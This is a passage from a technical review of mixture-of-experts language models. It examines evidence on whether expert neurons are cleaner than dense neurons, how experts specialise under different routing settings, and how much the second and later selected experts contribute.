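Herbst and colleagues use the best layer in both kinds of model so that a dense model doesn't lose because someone examined the wrong layer. They filter the tokens to measure how an expert represents the inputs it actually receives, and they acknowledge that the router has already done some coarse sorting. This justifies the filtering well if the aim is to explain a running model, since the expert's neurons never process the other tokens, but less well if the aim is to show that sparse routing leads training to produce more specialised neurons. They also count how many experts come within 95% of the best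 score for each concept. This helps to detect when only one expert scores well by chance, but an uneven mix of tokens could raise many experts' scores at once.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tried to separate the router's sorting from the neurons' own selectivity by sorting the tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. It rated a neuron as more selective when fewer distinct tokens accounted for its strongest activations. Expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens by k-means made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

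This is the most direct evidence that the filter matters, although it uses a different measure from the probes. The result may not hold for every model. inneratom-ai had not yet run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token being processed.

### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, one can describe the expert as a whole. To test this, they split two million tokens of varied text into 32-token snippets and ran them through three models. For each expert, they ranked the snippets by the length of the expert's largest weighted output in each. A language model then read 20 of the top 40 snippets, along with the tokens that the expert promoted most where its output was strongest, and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert.

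A second call to a language model checked the label against ten other snippets from the same top 40 and ten from other experts in the layer. For each snippet, the model classified whether the highlighted tokens fitted the label. Both calls used Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The test covered every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of ERNIE and three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, over a thousand experts in all.

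Most experts scored above 0.8. Qwen3 had the highest average, with many experts above 0.9, while ERNIE's scores were slightly lower and more variable. Herbst and colleagues attribute Qwen3's higher scores to its sparser routing, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and ERNIE has a lower routing ratio than OLMoE. In this test too, experts scored high with k = 8.

High scores mean that the labels fit the snippets on which an expert activates most strongly. The forty snippets are less than 0.1% of the roughly 62,500 in the sample, but an expert in OLMoE processes an eighth of all tokens on average, so the label may not describe what it does on the rest. The scores also lack a dense baseline, such as labels for groups of neurons from a dense model, so they aren't evidence that experts are easier to label than other groups of the same size.

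A label can also score well and still misdescribe the expert. One expert in layer 9 of OLMoE got the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with a score of 0.88. On closer study, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it responds to recurring letter sequences such as "iy" and "awa" inside names and promotes similar-looking fragments. It also responded to part of "GuruFocus", the name of a financial website.

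### Failed labels

The appendix to the paper examines five experts with unusually low scores. In most of them, the label was too narrow:

| Expert | What the label required | What the expert does | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Word endings in names, brands and technical terms | Responds to tokens after prefixes such as "up" and "off" | 0.38 |
| OLMoE, layer 11 | Completing common abbreviations | Completes abbreviations, words, file paths and web addresses | 0.46 |
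| OLMoE, layer 15 | Verbs of achievement or overcoming | Promotes many kinds of verb | 0.18 |
| Qwen3, layer 24 | Philosophical, legal or logical propositions | Responds to explanation and causal reasoning on any subject | 0.30 |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | An explanation after "this" or "that" | Responds to explanations with other subjects too | 0.18 |

The layer 11 expert shows how this happens. The abbreviation "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets used to write its label, and the language model based the label on it. The checker then accepted only three of the ten genuine examples. The expert also does other work, such as continuing "j" as "jungle" and "N" as "Nissen".

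Herbst and colleagues blame the labelling procedure for these failures, convincingly in most cases. The layer 11 expert is less clear. The description "completes a string from its first characters" covers all of its work, but someone else could count abbreviations, words and file paths as separate functions. Low scores therefore don't prove that an expert is polysemantic, and a broad enough label can make almost any expert look coherent.

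### Checking the labels against predictions

Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts affect the model's predictions as their labels imply, using ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. A language model wrote 20 test cases for each expert based only on its label, and the researchers then checked the cases by hand. Every case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

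They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target word's score. In most cases, the tested expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. On control prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases.

The value of k makes these numbers less impressive than they seem. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so any selected expert that makes a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. The cases where the expert ranked first are much better evidence. The 80% figure is close to what chance would give, because with even routing an expert is not selected on 56/64 = 87.5% of tokens. The router consistently selected the expert on the prompts written for it, which is still informative because chance would give only 12.5%.

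This test estimates each expert's direct contribution to the final scores. Herbst and colleagues call it causal, but it didn't involve changing or removing any expert. It also leaves out effects that pass through later layers. For an expert in layer 4 of 16, those effects could be most of its influence.

### Changing only the routing

Finished language models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of k. In *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, Liu (2026) trained small networks with different routing but the same number of experts (N = 8) and the same expert width (128). The networks ran either the top two experts with renormalised weights or all eight with ordinary softmax weights, which Liu calls fully soft routing. Liu also trained a dense network with a single block as wide as one expert.

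Liu measured properties of experts and did not test neurons for concepts. One property was sensitivity, the most that an expert can amplify a small change in its input. Another was how similarly the experts respond to such changes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Liu also counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in an expert's inputs, weighting each input by the expert's gating weight. Fewer directions mean that the expert handles a simpler range of inputs.

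For three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia text, the results were:

| Measure | Dense | Top two of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (average over experts) | 2.95 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity (range over experts) | – | 0.08–0.71 | 0.35–0.54 |
| Directions for 90% of input variation | about 20 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Average similarity between experts | – | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The experts received a much simpler range of inputs than the dense block, but whether two or eight of them ran made no detectable difference to that range. Liu suggests that load balancing matters, rather than sparsity itself. Another possibility is that soft routing was sparse in effect, since the softmax can give most experts almost no weight. Tokens on which an expert has little weight barely affect Liu's measurement of that expert.

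Random inputs reversed the result found on text. The dense block needed about three directions, while the experts needed more than 20. Inputs to the experts were also more concentrated when only two experts ran than when all eight did. Liu attributes the reversal to the structure of language, which random data lacks. The training targets were also random and unrelated to the inputs, so these networks had no general pattern to learn.

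The results on text are more relevant, but they come from a tiny model trained on a very small dataset. They suggest that k may matter less than having a router at all. They don't separate the effect of k from that of the routing ratio, because with N fixed at eight, going from two active experts to eight also raises the ratio from 25% to 100%.

### If most neurons are already clean

Several studies from 2026 dispute the common view that neurons in dense models are badly polysemantic, which Herbst and colleagues take as their starting point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

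Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as "poles", because neurons in modern language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata adds that dense and mixture-of-experts models "seem roughly similar", and acknowledges how much the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on whether one counts weak activations.

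If this is right, the probing gap needs a different explanation. A natural one is that the gap reflects the total number of neurons, and k has no direct role. A probe starts from a concept the researcher chose and looks for a neuron that matches it, while Cammarata starts from a neuron and asks whether it has one main function. A dense model could therefore have a coherent neuron for mathematical notation in general and still fail a probe for denominators. Cammarata describes this pattern in image models, where a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car and a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. A mixture of experts has far more neurons than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so it is more likely to have one for denominators.

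Probes can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is, because they measure only when it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, instead looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, is active both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A probe for either subject would count the other as an error, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. That leaves little room for neurons in experts to do better on this measure, although they could still differ from neurons in dense models in when they fire.

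Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect clean neurons in both dense and sparsely routed models. Linsefors thinks superposition occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, and that having it in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. If so, sparse routing can't make neurons much cleaner by reducing superposition among them, because they have little of it in either kind of model.

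Even if individual neurons are easy to interpret, a prediction that involves thousands of them is not easy to explain. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai, this keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, and all of the neurons in the shared expert. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if one ranks the shared expert's neurons together with the rest.

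inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the rise in loss to other models. The dense Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, with the largest model needing the smallest share. But the largest also needed about 286,000 neurons per token, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. The lower share in Qwen3.6 hints at an advantage for mixtures of experts, but the models differ in size and family.

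Sparse routing limits how many neurons run on each token, which makes a model easier to interpret regardless of how clean the individual neurons are. In each layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 × 768 = 6,144 expert neurons on a token, compared with 9,728 neurons in the dense Qwen3-4B. Mixtral uses only two experts per token, but they are much wider, so it runs 2 × 14,336 = 28,672 neurons per layer, and accounting for all of them takes more work than in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

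## Do experts specialise, and does k affect it?

Experts do specialise, in the sense that the router sends measurably different tokens to different experts. Researchers disagree about what the specialties are and whether a person could name them. There is little evidence on how k affects specialisation, because most studies compare finished models that happen to have different values of k. However, the routing ratio sets an arithmetic limit on how far an expert can concentrate on one subject.

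### What might an expert specialise in?

The most intuitive account is that experts specialise in subjects, which Lasy and colleagues call the domain specialisation hypothesis. They think of a domain as a group of similar "micro-domains", so an expert in medicine would handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, whatever the subject of the text. Lasy and colleagues defend the superposed specialisation hypothesis that each expert handles a collection of largely unrelated micro-domains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that experts divide up the space of token vectors, so that an expert's specialty is a region of that space and need not match a human category.

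The accounts partly overlap. If a model's vectors group text by subject, the geometric account also predicts subject specialists. An expert whose inputs look unrelated may still perform one task on all of them.

### Early findings

Mixtral's developers looked for subject specialists by checking whether particular experts received more tokens from particular sources, such as scientific papers or code. Lasy and colleagues report that the developers found little variation and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for OpenMoE, another early open model family, whose developers found no coherent pattern by topic, language or task, but did find experts that favoured certain tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs.

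Later reports gave more support to the idea that experts specialise by subject. Wang and colleagues cite the reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that text from different domains activates markedly different experts. They suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its developers upcycled it from a dense model, so its experts began as copies. OpenMoE found that routing ignored context, which they attribute to insufficient training. When they put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a coding context, the two uses shared many experts in gpt-oss-20b's first layer but fewer in later layers.

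Mixtral's high routing ratio suggests a further explanation. Suppose we measure an expert's preference for a subject by dividing the subject's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. This is the same as

preference = (fraction of the subject's tokens that reach the expert) / (fraction of all tokens that reach the expert)

The numerator is at most 1, and with even load balancing the denominator is k/N, so the preference can't exceed N/k, which is 4 for Mixtral, 8 for OLMoE and 32 for DeepSeek-V3. An expert in Mixtral handles a quarter of all tokens, so it has to handle tokens from many subjects, however well the router sorts them. Raising k lowers the limit unless N rises in proportion.

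Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, where the limit on an expert's preference is 8, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. A few experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers, but most preferences were close to 1, so the limit alone can't explain why preferences are weak.

### Does routing respond to meaning?

Olson and colleagues tested whether the same word goes to different experts when its meaning changes. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry". The word has the same sense in both sentences of some pairs and different senses in others, as when people carry camping gear and sound carries over water. They asked each model to define the word in context and recorded which experts ran. In a second test they kept the sentence and changed the word, for example replacing "glorious" with "splendid", which preserves the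 meaning, or with "notable", which doesn't.

To compare models with different k and N, they corrected the overlap for chance. If two tokens share o experts, the score is

(o/k − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

Two tokens that share half their experts score 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1, where k = 8 and N = 256, but only 0.33 in Mixtral, where tokens are more likely to share one of their two experts by chance. With k = 1, two tokens either use the same expert or have none in common, which probably explains why the results for the two Llama 4 models were much noisier from layer to layer.

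In all six models and both tests, overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same. The differences were statistically clear but small, a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, and were largest in the middle layers. Larger models generally showed stronger effects, but Llama 4 Scout showed a pronounced effect despite its modest size. The effect doesn't follow k in any obvious way, since Scout has k = 1 and DeepSeek-R1, which had the clearest pattern across layers, has k = 8.

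These results count against the view that routing depends only on the token's identity. They don't favour any of the four accounts, because any router whose input vectors contain information about context should respond to meaning to some extent.

### Unrelated features in one expert

One reason Lasy and colleagues give to expect experts to handle unrelated features is that, as in superposition, features that seldom occur together interfere little. An expert therefore loses little by handling both bruises and electronic components. Anatomy and disease would interfere more because they often occur together.

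This argument seems to work better when k is above one. If a token involves both anatomy and disease, and different experts handle them, the router can select both experts only if k is at least two. Superposed specialisation might therefore be easier with more active experts, but neither of the models Lasy and colleagues studied has k = 1, so their results can't test this.

Their other reason is load balancing. A small training batch may contain text on only a few subjects. If the penalty pushes the router to spread those tokens evenly, the router has to send each subject's tokens to many experts, and each expert ends up handling many subjects. They note that OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, which weakens the argument for that model unless its training balanced tokens over smaller groups.

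To test the hypotheses, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break token vectors into features. For each expert, they computed a margin, the expert's score minus the score it had to beat to be selected, and estimated how much each feature added to that margin. They kept the 20 features whose contributions were most specific to cases where the router selected the expert. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

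If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features should fall into one cluster, whereas random assignment to 50 equal clusters would spread them across about 16.6 on average. The features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but much less than they would if each had a single subject.

A prediction of one cluster per expert is too strict when several experts run on each token. In both models, an expert processes an eighth of all tokens on average. If the 50 clusters accounted for equal amounts of text, each expert would have to handle about six of them, even if the router sorted tokens perfectly by subject. A count of 11 is still well above six, but the gap is smaller than in the published comparison with one. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. When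 four or eight experts respond to the same feature, it appears on only one expert's list, and the weaker features that replace it on the other lists could make them look more mixed.

The features also predict routing well. A classifier that used them to predict whether each expert would run had an average F1 score of 0.74 in layer 11 of OLMoE and 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.56 and 0.30. Routing depended on many features at once. With only the strongest feature on each token, the score for gpt-oss-20b fell to 0.19, and with 32 features it was 0.63. The features predicted routing less well in layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors poorly. The classifier scored only 0.44 there, lower than one that used the vectors' largest coordinates directly.

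RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues built on this, uses a language model to write one description of when each expert runs. The model receives examples for each of the expert's 45 most important features, including cases where the feature is present but the router did not select the expert. A second model then uses the description to predict whether passages contain tokens routed to the expert. Only 15% of the test passages do, so answering "yes" every time gives an F1 score of 0.26.

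| Basis for predicting when an expert runs | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The middle row shows results for the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues. In their own test, where half the snippets were positive, most experts scored above 0.8. On this harder test, 19% of their labels for OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

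RouterInterp's scores are better but not high. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, 47% of the second model's flags were correct, and it flagged 64% of the passages it should have. The descriptions are also long lists. One expert in layer 12 responds to bruises and other injuries, to code and legal citations, to the endings of brand names, and to diodes and resistors. Going from 25 features to 45 made the average description about 90 tokens longer and raised its score by only about 0.03.

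Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts are highly polysemantic in their routing. Some experts prefer one language or affect whether a model refuses requests, but they argue that these are not counterexamples, because the same experts may do many other things too. Their evidence is strong against experts that specialise in broad subjects but weaker against experts that specialise in tasks, because the clusters group features by what the input means. An expert might apply the same operation to inputs with unrelated meanings, such as bruises and diodes. They suggest that future work should test this possibility.

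### Routing as geometry

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that the router is linear. If two tokens have vectors x and x′, their scores for expert i differ by w_i · (x − x′), where w_i is the expert's router vector. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and usually go to the same experts. They also prove a tighter bound on this difference that uses only the directions in which the token vectors vary most, and their measurements on five models fit it.

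Similar scores don't imply similar vectors. OLMoE's router turns a vector with 2,048 coordinates into 64 scores, so vectors can differ in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing the scores. Wang and colleagues found that very different tokens sometimes had similar scores. This undercuts their abstract's claim that similar vectors are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, since their results support only "sufficient".

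They also prove, for a simplified model, that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever all tokens have in common. If a shared component of the vectors raised one expert's score, that expert would receive too many tokens. The easiest way to avoid this is to have the component affect every expert's score equally. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, the router does suppress the main shared direction in deeper layers. Two models trained without a penalty don't show this pattern, but they also used a different optimiser, so the penalty may not be the reason for the difference.

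None of this shows that experts are uninterpretable, since token vectors could be organised by subject. Wang and colleagues rely on three observations to argue that experts are uninterpretable.

Researchers ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the load. When different models had written solutions to the same problem, these sets overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as when one model had written solutions to different problems. If every expert had the same load, each set would contain 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67%. The overlap was much higher when the same model had written both solutions to the same problem, which suggests that routing depends partly on the writer's style, a property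 people can recognise.

A prompt's routing didn't predict the routing of the answer. In Ling-mini, pairs of related prompts used nearly the same experts, but as the model wrote its answers, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

When processing prompts, the last layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. This raised the model's loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more harm when the text included answers. They suspect that these layers are already preparing the start of the reply, which in gpt-oss-20b is nearly always the same. Removing the usual chat formatting weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5 didn't show it, so it may be due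 to how this one model was trained.

In one experiment, researchers removed the less important directions from token vectors in the tenth layer of several models, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, and checked which experts the router then chose. The top-ranked expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. A model with a larger k therefore runs more lower-ranked experts, whose selection can depend on minor details of the vector. A description of a token's main content is less likely to explain why those experts ran.

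### Experts that matter for a domain

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish domain experts, which the router prefers on text from a particular domain, from driver experts, whose router scores strongly affect the model's predictions on that text. They looked for both in Mixtral (k = 2), DeepSeekMoE 16B (k = 6) and Qwen1.5-MoE (k = 4), using television dialogue labelled by emotion, general-knowledge questions and school mathematics. Most activations went to general experts with no marked preference, which is consistent with work on "standing committees" of experts that run on nearly everything.

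To check that the experts matter, they multiplied the experts' router scores by a factor such as 0.8 or 1.2. Lowering the driver experts' scores cut accuracy on mathematics by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model, while lowering the domain experts' scores cut it by 1 to 3 points. So the experts that a subject activates most are not always the ones its answers depend on most. Raising either group's scores improved accuracy slightly. In each of the three models, the gains for the two groups were identical to four decimal places, which suggests that the groups overlap heavily on mathematics or that the table contains an error. The comparison is with the unmodified model, so it doesn't show how much harm the same change to other experts would do.

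Hu and colleagues also report that specialisation was strongest in Mixtral, even though it has the fewest experts. Their measure is unsuitable for comparing these models, so this result is not good evidence for a small k. The measure multiplies an expert's activation rate on a domain by the certainty of its gating weight, and the average activation rate is k/N, which is 25% in Mixtral, 9.4% in DeepSeekMoE and 6.7% in Qwen1.5-MoE. The paper also defines high scores as signs of specialisation but then cites Mixtral's low scores as evidence of it.

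### Eight languages and 32 experts

With real text, nobody knows which tokens should go to the same experts. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) made the answer clearer by training small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had one routed layer with k = 4 and N = 32. Dividing the 32 experts evenly among eight languages gives four per language, the same number that run on each token, so the natural specialist in this model is a group of four experts.

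Routing purity measures specialisation. It is the share of each expert's tokens that come from that expert's most common language, averaged over experts. Purity is 1 if every expert receives tokens from only one language and 0.125 if every expert receives all eight languages equally. The measure excludes tokens that belong to no particular language, such as digits and punctuation.

The limit from the routing ratio applies here too. With k = 8 and the same 32 experts, an evenly loaded expert would process a quarter of the tokens. Each language makes up only an eighth of the tokens, so purity could be at most 0.5, however good the router.

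Falke and colleagues first checked that grouping experts by language is useful. They built a reference router that restricts each language's distinctive tokens to four fixed experts and lets the model route other tokens freely. This router reached a lower loss than every learned router they tested. Restricting all tokens by language gave the worst results, because punctuation and numbers don't belong to one language. In the reference design, the same four experts run on every distinctively Korean token, so "Korean" is a correct label for each of them but doesn't show how they divide the work.

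Whether learned routers found such groups depended mainly on the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which training pushes the experts' loads towards equality. If the scope is one Korean sequence of 8,192 tokens, the layer makes 32,768 assignments, four per token, and perfect balance gives 1,024 to each of the 32 experts. Every expert then has to process Korean, and likewise every other language. If the scope covers 64 sequences in different languages, the Korean group can take all the Korean text while other groups take the rest.

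The results of 98 training runs fit this logic. With a scope of one sequence, weaker balancing raised purity but left some experts underused. With larger scopes, models could have both high purity and even loads, and these models also had lower loss. The choice of balancing method, whether penalties, biases or one of two assignment algorithms, mattered much less than the scope. This supports the load-balancing argument of Lasy and colleagues, except that the balancing scope matters more than the batch size. Falke and colleagues note that many public training frameworks balance over the tokens on a single device, which may hold only one sequence.

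When each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens, as in GShard, a device that holds a Korean sequence would quickly overload the Korean experts, and the layer would drop the excess tokens. Under strict limits, purity fell, and the lowest loss came from models with strong balancing over a small scope.

Languages with different scripts are about the easiest domains for a router to separate, so these experiments show how much specialisation balancing allows rather than how much occurs on ordinary English text. In a larger model, with k = 4, N = 128 and 9.6 billion parameters, a wider balancing scope also reduced the loss, most of all on scientific and mathematical text. Falke and colleagues attribute this to better specialisation, but they had no language labels to measure purity in that model. Purity also varied with depth in an eight-layer model, from low in the first routed layer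 to very high in the last.

### Training with different values of k

An appendix to the same paper comes closest to a controlled test of k. Falke and colleagues split the experts more finely while keeping the active and total capacity fixed:

| Design | k | N | Expert width | Natural group per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 32 | 1,280 | 4 experts |
| Finer | 8 | 64 | 640 | 8 experts |
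| Finest | 16 | 128 | 320 | 16 experts |

The routing ratio stays at 12.5%, so full purity remains possible in each design. Scope and balancing method had the same effects in all three. With finer experts, the models with the lowest loss had less balanced loads and higher purity, and Falke and colleagues infer that balanced loads matter less as experts get finer. A larger k therefore didn't prevent specialisation by language in these runs. Because N and the expert width changed along with k, we can't tell from these runs which of the three caused the shift. The number of experts that share a label also grew from four to 16.

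In *Elastic MoE*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added small trainable experts to Llama 2, a dense language model, and trained separate versions with different values of k, keeping N at 32. They recorded how often each pair of experts ran on the same token. With k = 2, training concentrated on a limited set of pairs. When they ran that model with six active experts, many pairs ran together that had rarely or never done so in training. A model trained with k = 6 had similar pairings in training and in use.

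Thirty-two experts form 496 pairs. A token activates one pair when k = 2 and 15 pairs when k = 6, so the average pair trains together 15 times as often when k = 6. Gu and colleagues argue that a model loses accuracy when it runs more experts than it trained with because some of those experts have rarely trained together. The average score of their k = 2 model was 47.9 with two active experts, 48.1 with four and 47.6 with six, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. Their remedy supports the explanation better. In each training step they drew two experts at random from a larger pool of high-scoring ones, so that more pairs trained together. This raised the score with six active experts to 49.1, or to 49.5 when combined with a penalty that made the router more decisive.

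They also found that models trained with a large k performed badly when run with fewer experts. This suggests that experts trained in larger groups depend more on each other, which would make each one harder to understand alone. But pairings and accuracy don't show what an expert specialises in. Raising k at fixed N also raises the routing ratio and active capacity.

### Why a fixed k may not fit the data

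*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem to explain how specialists can emerge during training. In its setup, each input belongs to one of several hidden clusters. The correct output is the sum of a function specific to that cluster and one shared by all clusters, but the shared function's contributions cancel when averaged over the clusters. For an example of this kind, the paper proves that a single network never learns the direction the shared function depends on, because the training signals from different clusters cancel.

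A mixture of experts can learn both functions. Random starting weights put each expert slightly closer to one cluster's function than to the others, and training with k = 1 increases this difference. The router then learns to send each cluster to the experts closest to its function. Once each expert receives only its own cluster, nothing cancels, and it can learn the shared function too.

The last stages of training use a different routing rule, which runs every expert with a score of at least zero. Kawata and colleagues explain that a fixed k might misroute inputs, because the number of experts that lean towards each cluster depends on chance. If k is larger than that number, the surplus places go to experts for other clusters. If k is smaller, the group may have no expert that the router always selects for the cluster. If eight experts each lean towards one of two clusters with equal probability,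 they split four and four only 27% of the time. With any other split, no single k matches both groups.

This is a reason for choosing the routing rule, but the theorem doesn't prove that a fixed k fails. Kawata and colleagues also mention that a fixed k may produce redundant experts, but they cite earlier work for this rather than deriving it. The mismatch would still matter for interpretation. A model with k = 8 has to activate eight experts even when only three are suited to a token, and a description of the other five based on such tokens would be misleading.

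### Which studies vary k?

| Study | Values of k (and N) | Where the variation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 1 (16 and 128), 2 (8), 6 (64), 8 (256) | Finished models |
| Lasy and colleagues | 4 (32), 8 (64) | Finished models |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 (8), 4 (60), 6 (64) | Finished models |
| Falke and colleagues, finer experts | 4 (32), 8 (64), 16 (128) | Training, with narrower experts at larger k |
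| Gu and colleagues | 2, 6 and others (32) | Training, with a higher routing ratio at larger k |

Wang and colleagues also studied models that were already trained. Kawata and colleagues changed the routing rule partway through training but did not compare fixed values of k. So only two of these studies vary k in training, and only the one with eight languages measures what experts specialise in.

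Among the finished models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE are again the most useful pair to compare because they share a routing ratio but differ in k. Their experts' features fell into almost the same number of clusters, 11.3 and 10.8, as would be expected if the mix of subjects in an expert depended on the ratio and not on k. But the two models also differ in size, training data and the autoencoders used to find the features, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect of k.

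## What do the second and later experts contribute?

When k = 8, seven later experts run on every token alongside the leading one, and anyone explaining the layer has to account for them or show that ignoring them does no harm. There are four plausible accounts of what they do:

- They add very little, because the leading expert does nearly all the work.
- They carry out general processing, such as handling grammar, that almost every input needs.
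- Each supplies a distinct part of the answer that the leading expert lacks.
- They do useful work on much the same information as the leading expert.

The evidence suggests that the later routed experts contribute little on average in DeepSeekMoE 16B, which has shared experts, but contribute substantially in OLMoE, which has none.

### How much can the leading expert do alone?

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoE Lens* that one routed expert is nearly enough in DeepSeekMoE 16B, which selects 6 of 64 experts and also runs two shared ones. Their main tool is early decoding. A model normally converts only its final vector into scores for the next token. Early decoding applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

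At each layer, researchers added the leading expert's output to the residual stream and decoded the result, then did the same with the combined output of all six selected experts. The predictions were nearly the same, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Running the model with one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5%.

The cosine similarity is weak evidence, because both vectors contain the same residual stream. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0, 0), the leading expert adds (0, 2, 0) and the later experts together add (0, 0, 2). The later experts then add as much as the leading one, in a perpendicular direction. Yet the vectors with and without them, (10, 2, 2) and (10, 2, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Even the residual stream alone has a similarity of 0.96 to the full result. Comparing only the experts' outputs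 gives 0.71, which better reflects what the later experts contribute.

The perplexity result is stronger because it measures predictions. However, dropping five routed experts leaves the two shared experts in place, so their outputs are still combined with the leading expert's. The 5% figure also comes from a chart of normalised log perplexity. If the 5% is a rise in the logarithm, the perplexity of a model with a loss of 2 would rise by about 10%, from 7.4 to 8.2.

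Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran a similar test on factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". They counted how often the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-ranked tokens.

| Model | Experts that ran | Correct answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Leading expert only | 0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared only | 3% |
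| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared and second-ranked | 4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared and leading | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Shared and all four selected | 85% |
| Mixtral | Leading expert only | 86% |
| Mixtral | Both selected | 90% |
| OLMoE | One expert | 15–19% |
| OLMoE | Three experts | 81% |
| OLMoE | Four experts | 83% |

In Qwen1.5-MoE, the top-ranked expert was almost sufficient alongside the shared expert, and the second-ranked expert could not replace the top-ranked one. Mixtral, with k = 2 and no shared experts, also lost little without its second expert. OLMoE, which normally runs eight experts, failed with one and recovered with three.

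OLMoE may fail partly because the layer's update to the residual stream becomes too small. OLMoE does not renormalise its gating weights, so removing seven experts also shortens this update. The improvement from one expert to three could come partly from restoring the update to the length that later layers were trained on, and partly from what the extra experts compute.

### Experts that run on almost everything

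Later experts might instead do work that every input needs. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for "standing committees", groups of routed experts that receive large router probabilities whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine areas and identified each layer's committee as follows.

1. For each area, average the softmax probability that the router gives each expert, and rank the experts by this average.
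2. Keep the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80% of the areas.
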